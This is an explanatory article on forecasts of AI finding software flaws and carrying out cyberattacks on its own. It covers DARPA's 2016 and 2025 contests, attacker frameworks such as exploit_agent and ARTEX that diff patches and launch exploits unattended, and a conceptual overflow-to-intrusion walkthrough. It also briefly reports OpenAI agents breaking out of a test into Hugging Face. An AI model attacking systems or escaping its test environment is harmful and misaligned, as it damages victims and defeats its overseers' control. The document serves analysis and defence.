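# Forecasts of when AI would find software vulnerabilities and carry out cyberattacks on its own

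## What is being forecast, and what counts as autonomous

Forecasts of autonomous hacking are predictions of when artificial intelligence (AI) will find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks and break into organisations without people doing the technical work. Researchers, government agencies, security companies and AI developers have made such predictions for about a decade, and more often since large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, became able to write and run code. A hospital that expects automated attacks within a year, rather than in ten, has more reason to spend money now on installing security updates faster. Whether a prediction came true depends on which event the forecaster meant and how much human involvement "autonomous" allows.

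### From a flaw to a theft

A hypothetical file-sharing program, which schools and accountants run on their own web servers, makes a small preview of every picture a user uploads. It reads the picture's width and height from the header at the start of the file, multiplies them, and reserves that many bytes of memory, one for each pixel. It stores the product as a 32-bit number, which cannot exceed 4,294,967,295, so anything larger wraps round and starts again from zero. If the header gives 65,536 by 65,537 pixels, the true product is 4,295,032,832, but the program stores 65,536. It therefore reserves only 64 kilobytes, then copies in as much picture data as the file holds, running past the end of the reserved space and overwriting whatever lies next in memory.

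A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. For example, a server that still uses its factory password is vulnerable even if all its code is correct. *Vulnerability*, a glossary page from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term more broadly to include weaknesses in procedures and internal controls.

One way to find the flaw is fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer might upload millions of slightly damaged pictures to the file-sharing program and record each one that crashes it. Fuzzing requires no understanding of the code, but a crash doesn't show whether an attacker could do anything worse. A person or a language model could also read the source code and notice that nothing limits the multiplication.

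An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. In this example, it would be a specially built picture file. The attacker has to work out what sits in memory beyond the reserved space, put bytes there that make the program run the attacker's instructions, and get past the operating system's protections, such as the reshuffling of memory addresses each time a program starts. If this works, the attacker can run any command on the server remotely, which is called remote code execution.

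A vulnerability is a zero-day while no fix exists, usually because the vendor does not know of the flaw. Once a researcher reports it and the vendor publishes a patch, it is an n-day, which means it is known or fixed but still usable against every server whose owner has not updated it. The flaw also receives a public reference number called a CVE identifier. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations assign these numbers, ideally when they first make the flaw public. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new, see the added check on the multiplication and learn where to aim. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days.

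An intrusion is an attack on a real organisation's systems, from first access to theft, damage or control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* lists the stages in their usual order, and the invented flaw fits into them as follows:

- **Reconnaissance and scanning.** The attacker searches the internet for servers running the file-sharing program and finds an accountancy firm with the old version.
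- **Initial access.** The attacker uploads the picture file and gains the ability to run commands.
- **Persistence and privilege escalation.** The attacker leaves a webshell, a small script that keeps a way into the server open, and obtains an administrator's rights.
- **Internal reconnaissance and lateral movement.** A password in a backup script opens the machine that stores clients' tax records.
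- **Completion of objectives.** The attacker copies the records out, or encrypts them and demands a ransom.

The flaw did its work at only one of these stages. An attacker with a stolen password would not have needed it at all.

### The milestones

Forecasters have predicted several events, often without distinguishing them. AI reaches the *discovery milestone* when it finds a previously unknown vulnerability in widely used software. It reaches the *exploitation milestone* when it builds a working exploit for a real vulnerability without a person doing any of the technical work. It reaches the *intrusion milestone* when it carries out an intrusion, from first access to final outcome, without a person making any decisions along the way.

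Finding a flaw does not guarantee that anyone can use it. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, notes that a vulnerability causes harm only if an attacker can reach it and is able to exploit it. A model could correctly report the faulty multiplication in the file-sharing program but fail to defeat the memory protections. Or the accountancy firm might let only logged-in staff upload pictures, so an attacker without a login could not reach the flaw.

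An exploit can also exist without an intrusion. In May 2026, Google announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* the first zero-day exploit in an attacker's hands that it believed AI had helped develop. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool, and a criminal group planned to use it on a large scale. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), errors in the group's implementation probably interfered with its use. Google thought that its discovery of the plan might have prevented the campaign.

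Many claimed exploits do not work. Official patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, came out on 21 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of non-working exploits then appeared online and that security workers had to check each one. A forecast about exploitation therefore needs evidence that someone saw the code work.

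An intrusion also does not require finding a new vulnerability. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, quoted John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, as saying that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. An AI system could in principle carry out entire intrusions for years using n-days and stolen passwords, without ever finding a new flaw.

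A claim of automated "discovery" may involve flaws that are already known. In November 2026 Google's researchers described exploit_agent, a hacking framework they had found on an exposed server. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, works out what the vendor fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it. Google called this automating "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". But the vendor had already found the flaw, and NDTV pointed out that the framework was not necessarily finding anything previously unknown. The case therefore bears on the exploitation milestone, though the evidence is incomplete. The server held data stolen from victims, but NDTV noted that Google did not explicitly establish that any particular exploit from the framework had led to the theft.

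### Taking "autonomous" apart

People can agree on every fact about an attack and still disagree about whether it was autonomous, because "autonomous" can mean several things that vary independently.

With the attack frameworks that spread in 2026, a person usually chose the target. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* explained that the operator of a tool such as ARTEX supplies a target and an objective. A planner model then divides the work among other agents, which are models that act through software tools and use the result of each step to pick the next. The data on the exploit_agent server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, which suggests a person's preference but does not prove one. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had given them as a target.

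*Who built the scaffold?* A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure, and its builder makes many decisions in advance. Whoever wrote exploit_agent decided that it would watch for patches, compare versions and use the result against unpatched machines. A sceptic can fairly call this automation rather than autonomy. Computer worms have spread without human control since the 1980s, so a forecast that required only that no person be involved while the attack runs would have come true long before language models existed. A simple worm repeats its author's instructions, but Google found that the newer frameworks use feedback from the target to change tactics during the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

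Judging a system's autonomy requires knowing who checked its output. If it files 100 vulnerability reports and three are real, someone has to find those three, and that work is easy to overlook when crediting the system. Checking matters more for discovery than for attack because a report of a flaw can be plausible but wrong, whereas an exploit aimed at a live server either gives access or fails. The agent can read the result and try again, so an attacker who doesn't mind noise and wasted attempts can do without a reviewer.

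A human in the loop usually means a person who must approve, correct or choose steps while the system works. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* reports that Exploit_agent could launch an attack without asking for approval or waiting for further instructions. Human involvement can differ from stage to stage, however. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told the magazine that the framework automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". The server also held scripts for exploring a network and guessing passwords, but her description doesn't cover whether a person ran them.

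One question about autonomy is who could have stopped the system. The operator can usually switch it off. A company that supplies the model over the internet can cancel the account, but no supplier can cut off a model running on the attacker's own hardware, and exploit_agent used both kinds. Intervention also has to come in time. In one case described by Help Net Security, a network of hijacked computers used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to language models in about 24 hours before anyone revoked the credentials. In another campaign, NDTV reported, the security company GreyNoise counted at least 11 organisations compromised in 26 seconds, which would have given a human supervisor almost no chance to intervene.

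### Shares of actions and shares of decisions

Reports of AI-run attacks often reduce autonomy to a single percentage, such as the 80 to 90% that the AI developer Anthropic gave for an espionage campaign in 2025. The meaning of such a figure depends heavily on what was counted.

In a hypothetical version of the attack on the accountancy firm, the AI runs 1,000 commands and the human operator gives five approvals. The operator approves the choice of firm, the use of the exploit, the move to the machine with the tax records, the selection of files, and the time to copy them out. If each command and each approval counts as one action, the AI's share is 1,000 out of 1,005, or 99.5%. If only the choices that determined whom the attack hit and what it took are counted, the AI's share is zero, because the operator made all five.

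The first figure is also easy to inflate. If the scaffold checks 9,000 more network addresses one at a time, the total rises to 10,000 commands and the AI's share to 99.95%, although the operator has given up no control. Scanning all those addresses with a single command would barely change the figure. Decisions are harder to count, because someone has to judge which choices mattered. Suppose the agents also made 45 important choices, such as which password to try or which machine to approach next. Their share of decisions is then 45 out of 50, or 90%, even though the operator chose the victim and what to steal.

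A more informative test is what would have happened if nobody had answered the requests for approval. If the scaffold waits for permission, the operation would have stopped at the first request and stolen nothing, so it depended entirely on the five approvals. If the operator approved every request without reading it, removing the approval steps would have changed nothing, and the attack was effectively autonomous. The log of 1,005 actions would be the same in both cases, so neither percentage distinguishes them. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what the operator saw and whether the operator ever refused.

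### What makes a forecast testable

A forecast can be scored if it names an event that outsiders can recognise, a deadline and a probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that by 31 December 2027 a government agency or incident-response company will publish evidence of an intrusion in which an AI system went from first access to the theft of data, with no person approving or choosing any step after launch. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, which can only be judged over many forecasts.

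Failing to define the event is the most damaging defect in a forecast, as the conflicting accounts of Google's November 2026 findings show. The company's own announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), described such attacks as already here. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported an attack with no human in the loop at any stage. Infosecurity Magazine, working from the same research, reported that Google expected "sophisticated, fully autonomous" attacks in another three to six months. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, wrote that the company's analysts had put the threat at "Stage 5", at which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Two months earlier, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, Google had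 said that it had seen no fully autonomous, end-to-end attack in the wild. Someone who had predicted "a fully autonomous AI cyberattack by the end of 2026" would have been right by Otto's account, but by Infosecurity Magazine's the prediction had not yet come true. The published evidence best fits the narrowest reading, which is that a system went from patch to attempted break-in unattended.

The NCSC assessment of May 2025 is more careful but has the same weakness. It judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027". British officials attach a numerical range to "unlikely", so the forecast has a probability and a rough date, though "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. But the assessment does not define "advanced". If exploit_agent did break into a French website through a flaw that the vendor had already fixed, readers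 could still disagree about whether the attack was advanced enough to prove the judgement wrong.

Google's researchers also anticipated less human involvement and more stealth as models and frameworks improve, but they gave no date, so the prediction can't be shown to be wrong, however many years pass. Without a probability, nobody can tell how wrong a failed forecast was. If no sophisticated autonomous attack has occurred when the three-to-six-month window ends in May 2027, a forecaster who had been 55% sure of one would get a Brier score of 0.30, and one who had been 95% sure would get 0.90, where lower is better. The word "expects" could describe either forecaster.

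Conditions can also make a forecast hard to prove wrong. The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable by 2027, assuming that defences lagged or did not change. Defences always change somewhat, so it is unclear when the forecast applies. "More vulnerable" also needs a measure. Otto reported that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. The rise fits a prediction that AI would increase such attacks, but the count does not show how many of the 22 involved AI. Time-horizon forecasts do have a measure, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Someone still has to decide what length of task amounts to an intrusion.

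Even a well-made forecast can be checked only if someone observes the event. Google learned of exploit_agent because its operator had left a server exposed, and a more careful operator might have run the same system for months undetected. The first autonomous attack may therefore have happened before the first public report of one. The observer can also have a commercial interest in the event. NDTV noted that Google's announcement promoted the company's defensive products alongside its findings.

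## The DARPA contests of 2016 and 2025 and the predictions of machine-speed hacking

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest between machines, in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The seven finalists were cyber reasoning systems, programs built to find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Several early predictions about automated hacking drew on the result. In 2023 DARPA began a successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, whose systems used language models and worked on real open-source software.

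### The 2016 final

More than 100 teams entered the contest, and a qualifying round in June 2015 cut them to seven. David Brumley, whose company ForAllSecure built the winning system, Mayhem, described the final in IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*. The teams set up their machines the night before and then lost all access to them. Over nearly 100 rounds, the machines received programs they had never seen and had minutes to analyse each one. They earned points for proving flaws in rivals' copies of the programs and for patching their own copies without slowing them down. Because a patch could slow a program too much to be worthwhile, Mayhem had to decide when to leave a known flaw unpatched.

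The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system the organisers had stripped down for the contest. Programs on DECREE could do little more than read input, write output, reserve memory and draw random numbers, whereas programs on an ordinary computer can also open files, start other programs and communicate over networks. The machines received only the compiled code, without the human-readable source.

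Mayhem combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as unknowns and calculates which values would make the program reach a given point in its code. Suppose the file-sharing program from the earlier example accepts a picture only if the file starts with a particular four-byte marker. A fuzzer that guesses those bytes at random succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. Symbolic execution follows the code and records a condition at each branch. In this example, the first four bytes must equal the marker to pass the first check, and width times height must exceed 4,294,967,295 to cause the overflow. A program called a solver then finds values that meet all the conditions, and those values make up the file.

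The difficulty is that each yes-or-no branch can double the number of possible paths, so 40 independent branches give 2⁴⁰ paths, or about 1.1 trillion. Brumley's team found ways to merge and discard paths, and ran symbolic execution in parallel with a fuzzer. The team told Defense One (2016) that the fuzzer found shallow bugs quickly but failed on complex cases, while symbolic execution reached deep into a program but was sometimes too slow to explore every path. Symbolic execution worked out an input that got past a difficult check and passed it to the fuzzer, which then tried large numbers of variations on the code behind the check. Shellphish, the university team that came third, used a similar combination and detected a flaw called Crackaddr, which people had long thought no machine could find.

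Mayhem stopped submitting anything after round 40, and the organisers refused to let the team restart it, but its lead was large enough to win. According to Firstpost's *Mayhem wins DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, the seven machines found 650 flaws between them and rewrote 421 programs, and DARPA spent $55 million on the effort.

The next day Mayhem entered Capture the Flag, the human contest at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in the same city. Teams in this contest defend their own computers while attacking everyone else's. Mayhem came last overall, although it was not always last in every category.

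### What people predicted

On 9 December 2014, before any machine had competed, Mike Walker, who ran the challenge for DARPA, said, "I believe the world series of hacking will soon be won by a machine," according to Nextgov's *Why Even the Best Hackers Could Soon be Outsmarted by Machines*. He gave no date, and he was more cautious about the systems that teams were building. In *Machine vs. Machine*, a talk on the contest's first year, he said that the first generation would not be able to compete meaningfully with expert analysts or defend networks in daily use.

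Walker's most testable forecast concerned Mayhem's chances against the human teams. DARPA (2016) quoted him as saying that any finish except last place "would be shocking". Gynophage, a Capture the Flag organiser, was more hopeful and said in MIT Technology Review's *Pentagon Bot Battle Shows How Computers Can Fix Their Own Flaws* that the winning machine "could absolutely be in the top five". Mayhem finished last, as Walker had predicted. The hackers Defense One (2015) had interviewed a year earlier were also right, as they had all expected it to be years before a machine beat people at hacking.

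Walker mostly predicted better defence in the longer term. In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), he compared the final to the Wright brothers' first flight and said it would hasten the end of attackers' inherent advantage. He expected people and machines to work as partners. Brumley agreed in February 2019, writing that systems like his would work alongside human experts "for a good while to come" and would handle the job alone only "in the more distant future", though neither man named a year.

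After the 2016 contest, the security technologist Bruce Schneier guessed that AI systems would routinely beat human teams in about a decade, or around 2026. In a January 2022 essay, later posted on Schneier on Security as *AIs as Computer Hackers*, he no longer knew whether that was on track. By then DARPA had not repeated the event, although China had held at least seven similar contests since 2017, many closed to foreigners and some hosted by its military. The AI Cyber Challenge did not test Schneier's guess, because its systems competed only with one another.

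In *Machine Learning Will Transform How We Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2018), Schneier predicted that attackers would first use automated flaw-finders on existing software and discover hundreds or thousands of usable flaws, many of them in cheap connected devices that nobody could patch. Developers would eventually build the same tools into every compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable software, and so remove vulnerabilities before release. He did not give a date for either stage.

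The best-known forecast of that period was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Brundage, Avin and colleagues published in February 2018. They considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Attackers usually had to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring an attack to a few. They predicted that automation would reduce this trade-off, for example by letting one criminal send individually written phishing messages to thousands of people. They also expected attackers to exploit software flaws with automated hacking. The five years ended in early 2023 with no publicly known intrusion that an AI system had run by itself. The report described plausible threats without giving probabilities for them, so this outcome does not refute it.

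### Why the methods did not carry over quickly

Mayhem had worked on ordinary software before the contest. Brumley wrote that his team ran it in 2014 on every program in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. He said that in less than a week, with practically no human intervention, it reported nearly 14,000 unique vulnerabilities, of which 250 were new. If those figures are right and Mayhem counts as AI, then AI reached the discovery milestone two years before the 2016 final. Both conditions are open to argument. Brumley was selling the product, and he didn't say how many of the 250 an attacker could have used. Schneier pointed out that no team in the 2016 contest used modern machine learning, so a forecaster who meant systems that learn from data would not count Mayhem.

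The tool later found individual flaws for paying customers. According to Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon*, it took minutes to find a flaw in aircraft software, which the manufacturer confirmed and fixed, and two interns used it to earn a bug bounty from Netflix. But no machine followed that could handle any program without human help. Brumley said in 2019 that his company's service mostly pointed out problems that human experts then fixed.

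One reason was the operating system. Symbolic execution needs a mathematical description of everything a program can ask the system to do. That list was short for DECREE. On an ordinary computer, toolmakers have to describe files, network connections and several tasks running at once, and repeat much of this work for each operating system. The commercial version of Mayhem worked only on Linux programs.

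Real software also lacks a standard place to put test data. Someone usually has to write a harness, a small program that feeds generated input to one part of a larger program. For the file-sharing program, a harness might call the picture-reading code directly with made-up files, without starting the web server. The AI Cyber Challenge still depended on harnesses nine years later, and its organisers excluded five challenges from the scoring because those challenges had no harness.

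Many serious flaws also never cause a crash. If a web shop shows one customer another customer's invoices, the program still runs normally, so a fuzzer doesn't detect the flaw. Detecting it requires knowledge of what the shop is supposed to do.

In 2018, DARPA announced a successor programme called Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS). It aimed to find software flaws faster and at a larger scale by pairing people with machines, according to OODA Loop's *Human AI Augmentation is the Future of Cyberdefense* (2018).

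### The AI Cyber Challenge

The new contest returned to full automation. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, adds that during the rounds the systems could use the internet only to reach approved commercial language models and the resources needed to build the software.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the final from the finalists' source code and the organisers' records. They are well informed but not independent, since they include members of the winning team and of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the competition. The challenges used real projects written in C and Java, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers made most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old vulnerabilities, so that no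 language model could have seen the answers in its training data. In 16 of the 48 scored challenges, a system had to search a whole project for flaws, and in the other 32 it had to decide whether a set of recent changes introduced one.

A system could score in four ways:

- **A proof of vulnerability**, an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, earned one or two points.
- **A patch** that removed the flaw and kept the program working earned three to six.
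- **A verdict** on whether a warning from another analysis tool was genuine earned up to one.
- **A bundle** that correctly linked the findings about one flaw earned up to seven, and a wrong link could cost as much.

Late submissions earned as little as half the points. Inaccurate submissions reduced a system's total for that challenge, but the reduction was steep only when errors were common. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right 50% of the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Those figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. The rules therefore encouraged guessing more than a software maintainer would, since a maintainer has to read every wrong report.

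Kathleen Fisher, a DARPA office director, said in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) that the teams began as sceptics and expected traditional program analysis to win. By the final, all seven used language models, mostly together with fuzzers. In six systems, a model read the harness, worked out the input format it required and wrote a short Python script to generate test files for the fuzzer. Most teams also had models look for suspicious code and try to trigger the flaw directly. Three of these teams divided the work of triggering it between two agents, with one finding an input that reached the suspicious line and the other adjusting that input until it triggered the flaw. Inputs from failed attempts still gave the fuzzer useful starting points.

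This cooperation did some of the work that symbolic execution had done in 2016. When reaching a flaw required compressed data or text in a strict format, a model could read the code, recognise the format and write a script to produce valid data, without a complete mathematical description of the program. The model also made mistakes that a solver would not. No system found the flaws that required several cryptographic steps in a row, where one error makes the result invalid.

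All seven systems wrote patches in a loop. A model proposed a change, then the system rebuilt the program, reran the crashing input and usually ran the project's own tests. If the patch failed, the system gave the result back to the model for the next attempt.

The teams differed mainly in how much of the work they left to the models. The scores below come from Zhang and colleagues, and the spending figures from Trail of Bits.

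| Team and system | Approach | Score | Spent on models | Spent on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, Atlantis | Many independent methods side by side, with eight patching agents | 392.8 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| Trail of Bits, Buttercup | Fixed sequence of small tasks, using mid-priced models | 219.4 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
| Theori, RoboDuck | Agents that list suspected flaws, then prove and patch them | 210.7 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
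| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, FuzzingBrain | 23 separate model-driven strategies in a simple framework | 153.7 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| Shellphish, Artiphishell | 53 components covering a wide range of techniques | 135.9 | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug, BugBuster | Conventional fuzzing, with models in supporting roles | 105.0 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Lacrosse, Lacrosse | Fuzzing and several models under one task distributor | 9.6 | $631 | $7,100 |

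The ranking is weaker evidence about these designs than it appears, because Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to whether a system kept running for the full 143 hours. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early but nearly stopped scoring partway through, probably after a Wireshark challenge that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main coordinating machine ran out of memory and never recovered. RoboDuck also lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and would otherwise have come second.

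BugBuster is the best evidence for the teams' original scepticism. It had the second-highest score for finding flaws, 70.1 against 79.6 for Atlantis, while spending only $1,100 on language models. It came sixth overall because it lost most of its points for patches to a software bug.

### The results and their percentages

At the semifinal in August 2024, about 40 systems worked on altered versions of five projects, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. They also found one real bug in SQLite, which led Google's Big Sleep project to try its own AI agent on the same database.

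A year later the seven finalists together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. On stage, Carney gave these as 77% and 61%, using slides that put the total at 70 planted flaws (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*). DARPA's results page, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), gives 86% and 68% of 63 flaws. According to an editor's note on the page, the organisers had reviewed the total and corrected it.

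| | Out of 70 (stage slides) | Out of 63 (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| Found: 54 | 77% | 86% |
| Patched: 43 | 61% | 68% |

The corrected figures are the ones to use, and Zhang and colleagues also count 63 planted flaws. The seven missing flaws may have belonged to the five challenges that the organisers excluded, though neither DARPA nor Zhang's team says so. The results page still wrongly states that teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they had identified. They patched 43 of those 54, or 80%, and the 68% is a share of all 63 planted flaws.

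The same correction also makes the improvement since the semifinal larger. Teams found 22 of 59 flaws in that round, or 37%, so the share found rose by 49 percentage points rather than 40. Better language models can explain only part of the rise, because the two rounds used different projects and flaws, and the finalists had an extra year and $2 million each.

DARPA also reported an average of 45 minutes per patch, down from two hours at the semifinal, and a cost of about $152 per successful task. Carney's slides define a success as any accepted proof, patch, verdict or bundle, so $152 is not the cost of finding a flaw. Dividing the total spending of $359,000 by $152 gives roughly 2,360 successes, far more than the number of flaws, so many successes must have concerned the same flaws. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and found 28 vulnerabilities, or about $1,400 each, and patched 19 of them, or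 about $2,100 per patched vulnerability. Those amounts are still lower than many bug bounties, but they leave out the cost of building the system.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, 12 in Java projects and six in C projects, and said teams had supplied patches for 11. Project maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the 18. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, who had also been on the winning team in 2016, told DARPA that these finds were the biggest surprise, because he had expected his system to solve problems designed to be solved.

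### What planted flaws can show about attack

Planting flaws lets organisers measure what a system misses. When a tool reports 25 vulnerabilities in real software, nobody knows how many others it missed. In the final, the organisers knew that the seven systems together had missed nine of the 63 planted flaws. They could also check every success automatically, which removed most of the doubt about false reports.

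But a success rate on planted flaws depends on how difficult the organisers made them. To gauge that difficulty, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, for up to six hours on each relevant harness. Over three runs it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs usually have to follow stricter rules. Some of the C flaws were easy by design because the organisers wanted to test patching. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system which reliably combined this kind of fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

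The finalists found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, the clearest sign of what language models added. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that showed the system which lines had changed. An attacker who studies a vendor's patch has a similar advantage. The final is therefore better evidence about attacks on n-days than about finding zero-days in a large program with no hint of where to look.

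In the 2025 final, a crash was enough to prove a flaw, so entrants did not need to produce exploits. The 2016 contest came closer to the exploitation milestone, because Mayhem and its rivals had to attack one another's programs to score, without human help. It still fell short, because the vulnerabilities were artificial and the programs ran on an operating system that no organisation used.

Neither contest tested an intrusion, so the systems did not have to choose a victim, steal a password, move between machines or avoid notice. In the 2025 final, they also had the source code and a ready-made harness. An attacker may have both for open-source software but often lacks them for a company's private systems.

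In some respects, an attacker could do more than the contests showed. Because human help was banned, one full disk or wrong setting could end a team's chances. A criminal whose system stopped after 40 rounds would restart it and use it for as long as it was profitable. An attacker also needs only one exploitable flaw, while the scoring rewarded broad coverage and gave about three times as many points for a patch as for proving that a flaw existed.

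Patching a program is also harder to get right than breaking it, since an attacker does not have to keep it working. When Zhang and colleagues tested two patching agents separately from the finalists' systems, experts judged that 38% to 46% of the patches that had passed every automatic check were still wrong. Some stopped the crash but left the underlying fault, and others changed what the program did.

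The results are also dated, since the finalists relied on models such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues noted that models released in early 2026 were strikingly better at finding and repairing bugs. The flaws that every system missed in August 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what later systems would miss.

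## The claim that language models could not find new vulnerabilities, 2023 to 2025

The finalists in DARPA's 2025 contest found real flaws that nobody had planted. Two years earlier, many security specialists had doubted that language models could find such flaws. *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes three years in which the security community watched the models with curiosity and scepticism. Most published doubts were about the models then available and gave no date by which things might change, so they make poor forecasts. Later events still show which doubts were right and for how long.

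### The case for doubt

OpenAI hired outside security experts to test GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document published with the model, reports that the experts found GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code fitted into its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. It was poor at building exploits for those vulnerabilities, and OpenAI judged it less effective than existing tools at finding new ones. The standard version could hold 8,192 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 1,000 lines of C code, while a large program has hundreds of thousands of lines.

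Academic tests gave similar results. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) tested eight models on 228 pieces of code, some vulnerable and some patched. All eight raised many false alarms, often calling patched code vulnerable. In the earlier file-sharing example, this would mean reporting the faulty multiplication even after the vendor had added a check to prevent it. The models also changed their answers from one run to the next, and sometimes gave the right verdict for the wrong reason. Trivial edits, such as renaming a function or variable, led even the best models to wrong answers in roughly 17% to 26% of cases, depending on the kind of edit.

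In his January 2024 blog post *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the download tool curl, described a report of a buffer overflow in curl's WebSocket code. The report was in good English, included a proposed fix and looked better than the average first report. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the overflow and repeatedly questioned the reporter, whose replies he suspected a language model had written. He closed the report that afternoon because the flaw didn't exist.

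Curl's bug bounty had received 415 reports by then, of which 64 were real security problems and 77 were ordinary bugs or otherwise informative. The other 274 (66%) were neither. These figures cover several years and do not measure the effect of AI. Stenberg complained that bad reports used to be quick to spot, but that well-written bad reports took developers away from other work.

Attackers did not seem to gain much from language models either. In February 2024, OpenAI closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) said the groups had mostly used the company's models to look up public information, translate, find coding errors and do basic programming. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking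 beyond existing tools. The company had a commercial reason to play down the danger, and it could see only what these groups did on its own service.

The same month, the security researcher Chris Rohlf criticised a paper claiming that GPT-4 agents could hack websites by themselves. The agents had succeeded on 11 of 15 test sites, but they found only one flaw across about 50 real websites, which were chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained. That flaw exposed no personal data. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, objected that the paper did not compare the agents with sqlmap and Burp, established tools that already found and exploited the same kinds of flaws. Nobody had yet shown that a language model could find anything important that cheaper software would miss.

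### Tests on flaws that people had already found

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois published a more ambitious test, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. "One-day" is their term for an n-day. They collected 15 known flaws in open-source software, including WordPress plugins and runc, a program that runs software in isolated containers. They gave GPT-4 a web browser, a terminal, web search and a tool for running code, using a scaffold of only 91 lines.

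With the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts. On average, 40% of attempts succeeded and each attempt cost $3.52, so each success cost $8.80. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $25. The other nine models and two open-source vulnerability scanners exploited none of the flaws.

Without the description, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%, or one flaw in 15. It identified the correct vulnerability in five cases but could exploit only one of them. The agent tended to try several versions of one type of attack without going back to consider another. The test supported the claim that GPT-4 could exploit known flaws, but doubters could also cite the 7% figure as evidence of how badly the model did at finding them.

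Even the 87% was open to dispute. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws. Most were only a few lines long, and the US government's vulnerability database linked to them. The agent could search the web, so it might have copied the exploits rather than worked them out. At least nine of GPT-4's 13 successes involved a flaw with a public exploit, because only four flaws lacked one. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 a CVE description but no web access, it failed because the description omitted a detail that the public exploits contained.

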